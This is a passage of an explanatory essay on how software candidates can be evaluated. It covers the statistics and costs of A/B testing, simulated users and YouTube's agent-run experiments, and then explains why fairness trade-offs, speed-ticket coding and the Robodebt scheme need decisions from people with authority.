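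In the refund model, the first invariant would falsely accept the service that never pays, because that service is in ⟦*s*⟧ but not in *U*. It would also falsely reject the service that correctly refunds the second shirt, which is in *U* but not in ⟦*s*⟧.

Councilman and colleagues expect that language models could translate ordinary requests into the formal language, but they left that step for later work. They also note that a user might approve a specification that doesn't match what she wants. The shop's owner could approve "never refund an order twice" without thinking of the customer with two shirts. She would be more likely to notice the problem if the system, like TiCoder, also showed her a test in which that customer returns the second shirt and the service refuses the refund.

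## When only a live experiment can rank the candidates

The shop's owner can decide whether a customer who returns a second shirt should get a second refund, but she can't tell from the code whether refunding customers when the courier scans the return will bring more of them back than refunding them after the warehouse checks it. That depends on how much customers mind waiting, what other shops offer and whether customers notice the difference. A simulator can predict how fast a database will run because engineers know how the machine works. Engineers know much less about how customers behave, so the shop has to try both versions on real customers.

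### Running the experiment

Software companies usually call a production experiment an A/B test. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, describe how Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft run them. Applied to the refund service, the procedure would look roughly like this:

1. The owner chooses a main measure, such as the share of customers who order again within ninety days, and the smallest change she wants to detect.
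2. An engineer calculates how many customers the test needs.
3. Software assigns each customer at random to the current service (the control group) or the candidate (the treatment group).
4. Only a few customers get the candidate at first. The software compares the groups every few minutes and stops the test if, for example, crashes rise sharply. Otherwise it gradually includes more customers.
5. The engineer checks that the random assignment worked.
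6. At the planned end, she compares the main measure in the two groups.

The companies have to choose the main measure in advance because they compute over a thousand measures for each test, and at least one nearly always improves. A good main measure reflects the organisation's long-term aims but responds within a short test. Kohavi and colleagues suggest visits per user, since people who come back more often probably find the service useful. If a candidate brings more repeat orders but also costs more, someone has to decide how to weigh the two.

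Random assignment can fail in ways that are hard to see. In one example from the same article, a test that should have split users equally had 821,588 in the control group and 815,482 in the treatment group. Chance would produce a difference this large only about twice in a million tests, so the software marks the result as invalid. The news site Upworthy seems to have had such a problem for months. In *Author Correction*, which corrects a public archive of the site's headline experiments, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) report that a fault in how the site stored pages probably prevented it from showing headlines at random. The fault may have affected 7,004 of the 32,487 experiments, or 22%.

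### How many customers a test needs

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive a simple formula for the size of each group:

*n* = 16*σ*² / *δ*²

Here *σ*² is the variance of the measure, which describes how much it differs from customer to customer, and *δ* is the smallest difference the test should detect. With *n* customers in each group, the standard error of the measured difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is *σ*√(2/*n*). The usual test calls a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the versions are really equal, this happens 5% of the time. To detect a real difference in 80% of tests, that difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so

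*δ* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives about 15.7*σ*²/*δ*², which they round up to 16.

In the illustration, suppose 5% of refunded customers order again within ninety days, and the owner wants to detect a rise to 5.1%. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.0475. Each group therefore needs

*n* = 16 × 0.0475 / 0.001² = 760,000 customers

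The two groups together need 1.52 million customers. Even if the shop had 100,000 new refund customers a day, enrolling them all would take about 15 days, and the experiment would have to run another 90 days to give the last ones their full time to reorder. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many customers.

A rise from 5% to 5.1% is a relative improvement of 2%, which is large for an online experiment. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that relative effects on large sites are typically under 1% and rarely above 2% or 3%. At Airbnb's search service, the average successful experiment improved conversion, the share of users who take the desired step, by 0.3%. To detect an improvement that small, the refund shop would need about 34 million customers in each group and nearly two years to enrol them.

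A smaller test needs less traffic but can be very misleading. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published experiment, based on 919 visits, in which rounding the corners of website buttons appeared to increase clicks by 55%. They repeated the comparison on three websites, with about 1.9 million, 2.2 million and 2.8 million users, and estimated increases of 0.73%, 0.29% and 0.16%, none statistically distinguishable from zero. In a very small test, a modest effect can reach significance only if chance exaggerates it, so the most impressive results tend to be the most inflated.

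### A thousand candidates for one component

Large companies run more experiments with the same users by putting each person in many at once. Someone might see a new button colour in one test and a new ranking of search results in another. This doesn't help the shop compare a thousand refund services, because each refund can go through only one of them. The table shows what a full comparison would require, using the same invented figures and counting only enrolment time.

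| Design | Customers needed | Enrolment time |
|---|---|---|
| A separate control group for each candidate | 1.52 billion | 42 years |
| Batches of ten candidates, one control group per batch | 836 million | 23 years |
| All candidates at once, one control group of 760,000 | 761 million | 21 years |
| All candidates at once, one much larger control group | 404 million | 11 years |

Sharing a control group reduces the number of customers needed by nearly half. But the comparison is fair only if the control customers used the service in the same period as the others, so a single control group for all 1,000 candidates would require all the tests to run together. The owner would then wait decades for her first result. In the last row, the control group is about 32 times as large as each treatment group. The extra size is worthwhile because every comparison uses the control group, although Kohavi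 and colleagues (2022) raise several concerns about groups of unequal size.

Chance also produces false winners. If none of the thousand candidates affects repeat orders, about 50 will still differ significantly from the current service at the 5% level, and about 25 of those will look like improvements.

If 100 of the candidates really are better by the amount the test can detect, the shop will find about 80 of them. About 22 of the other 900 will also appear better (900 × 0.025), so about 22% of the apparent winners will be false. If only 10 are better, the shop will find about 8 real winners and 25 false ones.

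A stricter threshold reduces the number of false winners but requires more customers. Dividing the 5% threshold by 1,000 would roughly triple the size of each group. Testing the apparent winners again requires fewer customers. In the case with 100 good candidates, a second test of the 102 or so winners adds about 10% to the number of customers needed. About 64 of the 80 good ones will pass again, along with probably one or none of the useless ones. Some teams at the companies in the 2020 article by Kohavi and colleagues run a second test and get credit only for its result, because the first result may be exaggerated.

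### How often tested ideas succeed

The share of false winners depends on how many of the tested ideas are good. In the table below, from Kohavi and colleagues' 2022 paper, the success rate is the share of tested ideas that each organisation believes truly improved its main measure. The last column assumes tests with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| Organisation | Success rate | Apparent winners that are false |
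|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26.4% |

The companies may count successes differently, so these figures are rough. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, which analyzes 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform, similarly estimates that about 70% of the effects tested were truly zero, and that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false positives.

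Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports a win rate of about 12% in the two divisions that run most of the company's experiments. But about 64% of experiments produced a clear result, because Spotify also counts tests that detect harm or reliably find no effect. Most of the rest had a technical fault, collected too little data or ended early. Spotify's engineers find it easier to harm a mature product than to improve it, since a single bug is enough to cause harm.

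The people who proposed these ideas thought they were all worth building. Candidates from an automated search might succeed more or less often than these ideas did. If the search mostly makes small variations on the same program, many candidates may have no effect on customers.

### Costs that faster computers don't remove

Kohavi, Tang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that companies with mature testing systems were mainly limited by how fast they could come up with ideas and code them. Code generators should ease that limit, which makes the number of users available for experiments more important. Spotify already describes testing capacity as "one of the true currencies for innovation speed". In one year, more than 58 of its teams ran 520 experiments on the home screen of its mobile app alone.

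Experiments can also harm the people in them. If a candidate lowers the refund shop's repeat-order rate from 5% to 4.5%, testing it on 760,000 customers loses 3,800 orders. Automatic monitoring will catch a crash within minutes, but it can't catch this loss early because the outcome takes ninety days to appear.

Some effects fade. A customer may be delighted by her first same-day refund and take it for granted by the third, so a short test would mainly measure the delight. The reverse can also happen if people dislike a change until they get used to it.

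Other effects spread from one group to the other. Suppose faster refunds encourage customers in the treatment group to return more parcels, and the extra parcels slow down the warehouse. Refunds in the control group then get slower as well, so the comparison understates the damage. The shop could assign whole warehouses to each version, but then it would be comparing perhaps twenty warehouses instead of 1.5 million independent customers. Effects of earlier experiments can also persist. Companies look for these with A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version, so any systematic difference indicates a problem.

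### Replaying old records

An engineer can use fewer new customers by scoring candidates on past decisions. Suppose the shop's old service chose at random among ten payment delays last year, from zero to nine days, and recorded what each customer did next. A new candidate chooses a delay for each of those customers. The engineer keeps only the records in which the old service chose the same delay, and counts how many of those customers ordered again.

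About one record in ten will match the candidate's choice, so the shop needs about 7.6 million records to get 760,000 useful ones. If the candidate makes three such choices per order, only one record in a thousand will match. The shop can reuse the same records for every candidate. But if it tests a thousand useless candidates, some will still look like improvements by chance, so it would need new data to confirm the best ones.

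Replay also fails if the old service never did what the candidate does. A shop that has always paid customers after the warehouse check has no record of how they react to being paid earlier, and more computing power can't supply one.

### Measuring something sooner

The shop could shorten the wait with a proxy such as the next morning's satisfaction ratings. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues describe a website that offers a free 30-day trial. How much customers use the site in the first few days can be a good predictor of whether they will eventually pay. Companies combine such early indicators with a holdout, a group that stays on the old version for longer, to check whether the long-term results match the early ones.

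The shop needs to know whether changes that raise satisfaction also raise repeat orders, and it can learn this only from past experiments that measured both. Comparing satisfied customers with dissatisfied ones isn't enough, because loyal customers might be more satisfied and order more often for reasons unrelated to refunds. A proxy that worked for payment delays may also fail for a different kind of change, as the brightness proxy in *Janus* did when the search moved away from familiar proteins.

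### Dropping candidates early

Adaptive allocation gives more customers to candidates doing well and fewer to those doing badly. For example, the shop might try each of its thousand candidates on 10,000 customers and drop the worse half. This would use 10 million customers, or 100 days' supply.

With 10,000 customers, the typical chance error in each repeat-order rate is about 0.22 percentage points, roughly twice the 0.1-point improvement the shop is looking for. A candidate that is truly 0.1 points better than the rest has only about a 68% chance of surviving the first round. That round will almost certainly eliminate a candidate that lowers the rate by a full percentage point. Adaptive allocation therefore protects customers from very bad candidates much more easily than it finds slightly better ones. It also works slowly when the outcome is delayed, because the shop needs results from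 one round before it can plan the next.

The shop also can't stop an ordinary significance test as soon as a candidate pulls ahead, because checking the results every day makes it more likely that a candidate will appear to win by chance. Some testing platforms use statistical methods that allow for repeated checks.

### Simulated customers

Language models can also simulate users. *AgentA/B* (2025) compared 1,000 simulated shoppers with 2 million people in a parallel live experiment. The simulated shoppers bought at a similar rate and used the search filters in a similar way, but they had shorter sessions, searched less and looked at fewer products. *AgentA/B* presents the method as a complement to testing on people.

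A similar purchase rate among simulated and real customers is only weak evidence that the simulation can rank candidates, because the shop needs to know the difference between two versions, which may be a tenth of a percentage point. Simulating more customers reduces random error but not bias. If the simulated customers overstate the benefit of faster refunds by 0.3 percentage points, that error will remain even with a million of them.

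More realistic simulated users may reduce the bias. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Łajewska and Mansour (2026) build each simulated user from records of real behaviour and suggest using them to screen designs before a live test. They contrast this approach with two other systems from 2026. SimAB can predict the direction of an A/B test but generates its users from screenshots of the designs. SimGym replays real traffic through agents that operate a browser but needs detailed session records.

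Even an imperfect screen could help a great deal. Suppose 100 of the shop's thousand candidates are good, and it uses a simulation to pick 100 finalists, 50 of them good. The shop would lose half the good candidates, but live tests in batches of ten would take about 2.3 years of enrolment instead of 23, and false winners would fall from 22% to about 3% of all winners.

To find out whether a simulation is that good, the shop would have to compare its predictions with the results of many finished experiments. *SimUSER* (2025), which simulates users of recommendation services, draws on 55 past A/B tests. In a set that size, random guessing would pick the better version about 27 times, so a simulator would need roughly 36 correct predictions to make luck an unlikely explanation.

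### Agents that run live tests at YouTube

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system, run largely by agents, that combines offline scores with live experiments to work on the model that ranks YouTube videos for viewers. An offline agent runs every five minutes. It proposes changes to the model's code, starts training runs that take hours, and scores the results on viewing data. An online agent runs once a day. It reads a journal of all past results, ranks the candidates, and puts the most promising into live experiments. It also ends the experiments of candidates that have fallen in the ranking. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the live results.

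Wang and colleagues report live results for nine changes on two parts of YouTube. Two of the changes were meant to speed up training without doing harm. The other seven significantly improved the main measure for their part of YouTube, and six also improved the measure for YouTube as a whole. The seventh, a refinement to the model's structure, gained 0.12% on its own part but showed no significant change across YouTube (−0.02%).

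On the YouTube-wide measure, the agents' improvements were on average larger than 64% of the launches that engineers had made by hand on the same part of YouTube in the previous six months. The significant gains on that measure were only 0.03% to 0.08%, which YouTube could detect because it has billions of users. The refund shop would need about 1.2 billion customers in each group to detect a relative change of 0.05% in its repeat-order rate.

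The paper mentions hundreds of potential solutions for one part of the model and a rate on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for engineers, but it doesn't report how many candidates reached live testing. Without that number, nobody outside Google can estimate how many false winners to expect. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the reported gains, though two of the six YouTube-wide gains could be as small as 0.01% within their margins of error. The nine changes are also mostly successes, so they don't show how often a good offline score leads to a good live result.

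In one case, the agents had no offline score. They adjusted four numbers in the model's reward using only live experiments, and in two weeks found settings that improved both measures, which engineers had failed to do in several months. This suggests that agents can choose live experiments well, at least on a site with enough users and measures that respond quickly. Model usage cost about $20,000 over six months, not including the computing needed to train each candidate.

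Few other agents learn from live results. *CORAL* (2026) describes one that does, and notes that most agents for improving recommenders work on the model or the offline development process. Where evaluation is entirely offline, the slow step may be finding good ideas, which *AutoRSE* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck. *AutoRSE* gave agents one AI processor and 12 hours to improve an existing recommendation algorithm. They raised its scores but rarely changed the core algorithm, and ideas from human experts and recent research led to much larger gains than the agents' own. Better ideas would also help the refund shop, since more of its live tests would go to candidates with a real chance of success.

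YouTube's agents take their aims from their instructions, which list the live measures in order of importance and set limits on others, for example that one may rise by no more than 1%.

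## When the evaluator depends on a policy decision

When two candidates do well on different measures, the refund shop needs instructions like YouTube's. Someone has to decide how much of one measure the shop should give up to improve another.

### Speed against cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two candidates both pay the right amount exactly once. The fast one uses the bank's express service, so customers wait one day on average and each refund costs the shop $0.50 to process. The cheap one takes three days and costs $0.20. To rank them, an engineer can put a price *w* on each day a customer waits:

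score = processing cost + *w* × days

A lower score is better. The winner depends on *w*:

| Price of a day's wait | Fast candidate | Cheap candidate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.60 | $0.50 | Cheap |
| $0.15 | $0.65 | $0.65 | Tie |
| $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.95 | Fast |

Measuring the candidates more precisely doesn't give the engineer a value for *w*. She might find that the fast candidate takes 1.02 days and costs $0.497, while the cheap one takes 2.98 days and costs $0.203. The ranking still reverses at $0.15 per day (0.294 / 1.96), and she still has to ask the owner whether the shop's *w* is above or below that.

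A live experiment could estimate how much profit the shop loses for each day of delay, but the owner may also want customers to get their own money back promptly whether or not they shop there again.

She could set a limit instead of a price. "The cheapest program that pays within two days" selects the fast candidate, and "the fastest program that costs at most 30 cents" selects the cheap one.

### Two standards of fairness that conflict

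Sometimes people agree on an aim, such as fairness, but have different standards for it. Suppose the shop adds a program that flags refund requests as possible fraud, and the owner wants it to treat customers in two regions, A and B, equally. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that connects four quantities within any group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of all requests that are fraudulent.
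- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of fraudulent requests that the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of honest requests that it flags.

The identity is

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The program correctly flags a fraction *p*(1 − FNR) of all requests. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the fraction of all requests wrongly flagged by the fraction that are honest, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate.

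Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in both regions, but 50% of requests are fraudulent in region A and 20% in region B. Given 1,000 requests from region A, the program flags 400 of the 500 fraudulent ones and 100 of the 500 honest ones, so the false positive rate is 20%. Given 1,000 from region B, it flags 160 of the 200 fraudulent ones and 40 of the 800 honest ones, so the false positive rate is 5%.

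A flag is equally reliable in both regions, and the program misses the same share of fraud in each. Yet an honest customer in region A is four times as likely to come under suspicion. The shop can remove that difference, but only by creating another:

| Design | Flags that are correct (A, B) | Fraud missed (A, B) | Honest requests flagged (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% |
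| Equal error rates | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Equal reliability and false alarms | 80%, 80% | 80%, 20% | 5%, 5% |

The design with equal error rates makes the program worse for honest customers in region B and no better for those in region A. The last design ignores a random three-quarters of the flags in region A, so it misses 400 of the 500 fraudulent requests there. An engineer can build and test any of the three designs, but the owner has to choose which one to use.

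Chouldechova was writing about a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating from COMPAS was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those rates and an equal PPV, the identity implies a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, even if the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each group. Both sides had therefore described the tool correctly. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

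Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions, stated here for the fraud program:

1. Among requests with a score of 0.7, 70% are fraudulent in each region, and likewise for every other score.
2. Fraudulent requests have the same average score, *x*, in both regions.
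3. Honest requests have the same average score, *y*, in both regions.

The first condition makes a region's average score equal to its base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. Rearranging gives

*y* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *x*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both regions but *p* is different, this can hold only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so the program predicts perfectly. The other exception is when the two regions have the same base rate. The program can then meet all three conditions by giving every request the same score, though this wouldn't help the shop find fraud.

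Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a method can nearly meet all three conditions only in cases close to one of these exceptions. The result applies to human judges as well as software, and no amount of computing power can change it.

But more computing can make the conflict smaller. If a better program raised the PPV to 0.98 in both regions and left the FNR at 0.2, the false positive rates would fall to about 1.6% and 0.4%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to about 1.2, and the owner might reasonably stop worrying. She would still have to decide what counts as fraud. If wearing a jacket once and returning it counts, the base rates change, and so do the figures that depend on them.

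### Turning a speed limit into code

Policy decisions can matter for rules that look purely numerical, as well as for vague ideas such as fairness. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to issue speeding tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. All worked from the same list of speed limits and the same speeds, recorded by a Toyota Prius on a commute.

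One group was told to implement "the letter of the law", while another worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions implementing the law's intent as an alternative to its letter, which would mean tolerating minor violations.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Suppose the car recorded its speed once a second and exceeded the limit in five separate stretches totalling ten minutes, never by more than 8 miles per hour. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets. One that treats each stretch as an offence issues five, and one that allows a 10-mile-per-hour margin issues none.

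The range covers all 52 programs, so it doesn't show how far the detailed specification reduced the disagreement. The specification probably helped, since it could have answered the question about readings and stretches directly, but whoever wrote it had to choose that answer. Robohub's report concludes that such choices need to be made by someone with rule-making authority. After the experiment, all but one of the programmers said they wouldn't want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the other said she would if she could build in an exemption for herself.

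A law as written may also be stricter than anyone intended. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that legislators wrote many laws assuming police would use discretion. Software that enforces such a law exactly can change its effect even though the text stays the same.

Baseball had a similar problem with its strike zone, the area a pitch must cross to count as a strike. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Major League Baseball spent seven years working out how to automate the call, although the rulebook defines the zone and cameras can track the ball. The league had to decide which strike zone to enforce, because umpires had never quite followed the rulebook, and the one it settled on differs from the official definition. It also had to decide when to use the system. Under the version introduced for the 2026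 season, umpires make the calls and teams can challenge some of them.

Some disagreements about a rule come from programmers' mistakes and don't need a policy decision. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of US bankruptcy law into a tool that tells people how the law applies to them. Six teams included a law student, but even those teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, and the participants didn't notice. These were students with little time, and a good language model might do better. Where lawyers already agree on what a law means, programmers can fix such mistakes by translating the law more carefully, without a new decision from a legislator.

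### Robodebt

Software can also follow a rule exactly even though nobody had the authority to make it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, recovered supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", according to the public inquiry into it, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that the scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year and based the debt on the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while receiving payments.

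Suppose a woman has no income for the first half of the year, reports this correctly and receives benefits. She then finds a job and earns $26,000 in the second half. Averaging assigns her $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to owe money.

A test suite could have confirmed that the software correctly divided every income by 26. The Royal Commission found that the method, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. More testing might have exposed the inaccuracy, for instance by comparing the averages with people's payslips. The legal fault was different, because the law already set out how to assess income and the officials running the scheme had no power to change that law.

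*Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian legal magazine LSJ, reports that the Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that the plan might need new legislation. The proposal that later went to Cabinet didn't disclose the averaging, and the Commission found it misleading. The scheme continued until the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. His government had campaigned on holding the inquiry, but the court's finding doesn't depend on his statement.

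### What it costs to decide with authority

In the refund shop, the decision about the fraud program might take a two-hour meeting of four people at $100 an hour each and five hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, for a total of $2,300. Generating and evaluating a thousand candidates cost $70 in the earlier example. But the decision covers every candidate, so it would still cost $2,300 if the shop generated a million.

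Delaying the decision can cost more than the meeting itself. If the new program would save the shop $500 a week and the managers take six weeks to agree, the shop misses out on $3,000 in savings, on top of the cost of the meeting.

Consultation takes longer when more people have a stake in the result. In 2024, Major League Baseball surveyed players, coaches and fans about its strike-zone system. Only 8% of players and coaches wanted the system to make every call, while 54% preferred the challenge system. Among fans, the figures were 23% and 47%. Without such a survey, an engineer might have assumed that the most accurate system should make all the calls. The league's seven years also included technical trials, so consultation accounts for only part of that time.

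People also need a way to appeal. In a submission to the Robodebt inquiry, UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a university centre for technology and law, argued that the authority making an automated decision should bear the burden of proof and give reasons. Handling appeals takes staff time, and the amount depends on the policy. Suppose every honest customer flagged by the shop appeals, and each appeal takes half an hour. For 1,000 requests from each region, appeals take 70 hours under the original design and 130 under the one with equal error rates. They take 32.5 hours under the last design, but it misses 440 fraudulent requests instead of 140.

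Appeals don't necessarily correct the rule. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running. The government kept using it, so winning an appeal didn't protect other people from the same method.

Holding someone accountable afterwards can be very expensive. The Robodebt inquiry had a budget of about $30 million, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. It heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Legal advice in 2015 would have cost a tiny fraction of that. But the warning already existed then, and no one was willing to act on it.

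These costs are a reason to automate a rule once somebody has properly authorised it. *Automated decision-making*, an Australian Senate committee report, lists efficiency, accuracy and consistency among the possible benefits. A program will apply an approved fraud rule the same way every time, which a tired employee may not do.

### What models can take over

A model might reduce these costs by forecasting the consequences of each candidate. The owner could then rule out some candidates without making a policy decision. If one candidate is both slower and more expensive than another, it is worse at any positive price for a day's wait. If speed and cost were unrelated among a thousand candidates, about seven would remain on average. With a third unrelated measure, such as complaints, about 29 would remain. In practice, faster programs often cost more, so more candidates would remain. The owner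 would still have to choose among them, but she could look at seven in a morning.

Forecasts can also show that a disagreement doesn't matter. If two managers argue over a rule that is forecast to affect three customers a year, they may accept either version. If the forecast shows a real trade-off, such as between allowing more fraud and putting more honest customers under suspicion, they have to decide how much each matters.

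Models can also summarise opinion. One could read ten thousand customer comments in minutes and report that most complaints concern slow refunds, which would save the shop much of the work of consultation. The owner would still have to decide whose opinions count. Customers who write comments may differ from those who don't, and the warehouse staff may want something else. Players and fans happened to rank baseball's three options in the same order. If they had disagreed, the league would still have had to decide whose opinions counted, even with a perfect summary of both groups.

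It might seem that a model could avoid this by predicting a vote. Suppose three managers will vote on the fraud designs, and a model correctly predicts how each would rank them:

| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Original | Equal error rates | Equal reliability and false alarms |
| Ben | Equal error rates | Equal reliability and false alarms | Original |
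| Cara | Equal reliability and false alarms | Original | Equal error rates |

Two of the three prefer the original to equal error rates, two prefer equal error rates to the last design, and two prefer the last design to the original. Every design loses to another by two votes to one, so the winner depends on which pair they vote on first. The model also needs the voting procedure, which someone must have chosen.

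The vote usually has a clear winner, and a good prediction could save the managers a meeting. But a predicted vote has no authority unless someone has agreed to be bound by it. Even if a model had shown in 2015 that Australia's parliament would certainly approve income averaging, the debts would have been unlawful until parliament did.

The owner of a private shop has more freedom than a government department. She could let a model settle any question worth less than $500 a year, as long as it records its choices and she can reverse them. That one decision might replace hundreds of small ones, which is probably the largest saving available here. She is still responsible for the results, and she has to check some of the record to know whether the arrangement is working.

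A default rule, such as deciding every unclear case in the customer's favour, can be cheaper still. In the earlier time-zone example, the shop would have paid $5,000 a year under this rule. A proper review would cost $5,300, made up of $2,300 for the review itself and $3,000 for six weeks' delay, so the default is slightly cheaper for the first year. After that, the default costs up to $5,000 a year more than the strictest rule, and a review starts to look worthwhile.

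Income averaging was also a convenient default, because it filled in fortnightly earnings that the department didn't have. But its mistakes fell on people who had received benefits, and nobody with the power to change the law had approved it. When the refund shop is unsure and pays a customer who asked a few hours late, it spends its own money, and the owner can approve that in one sentence.
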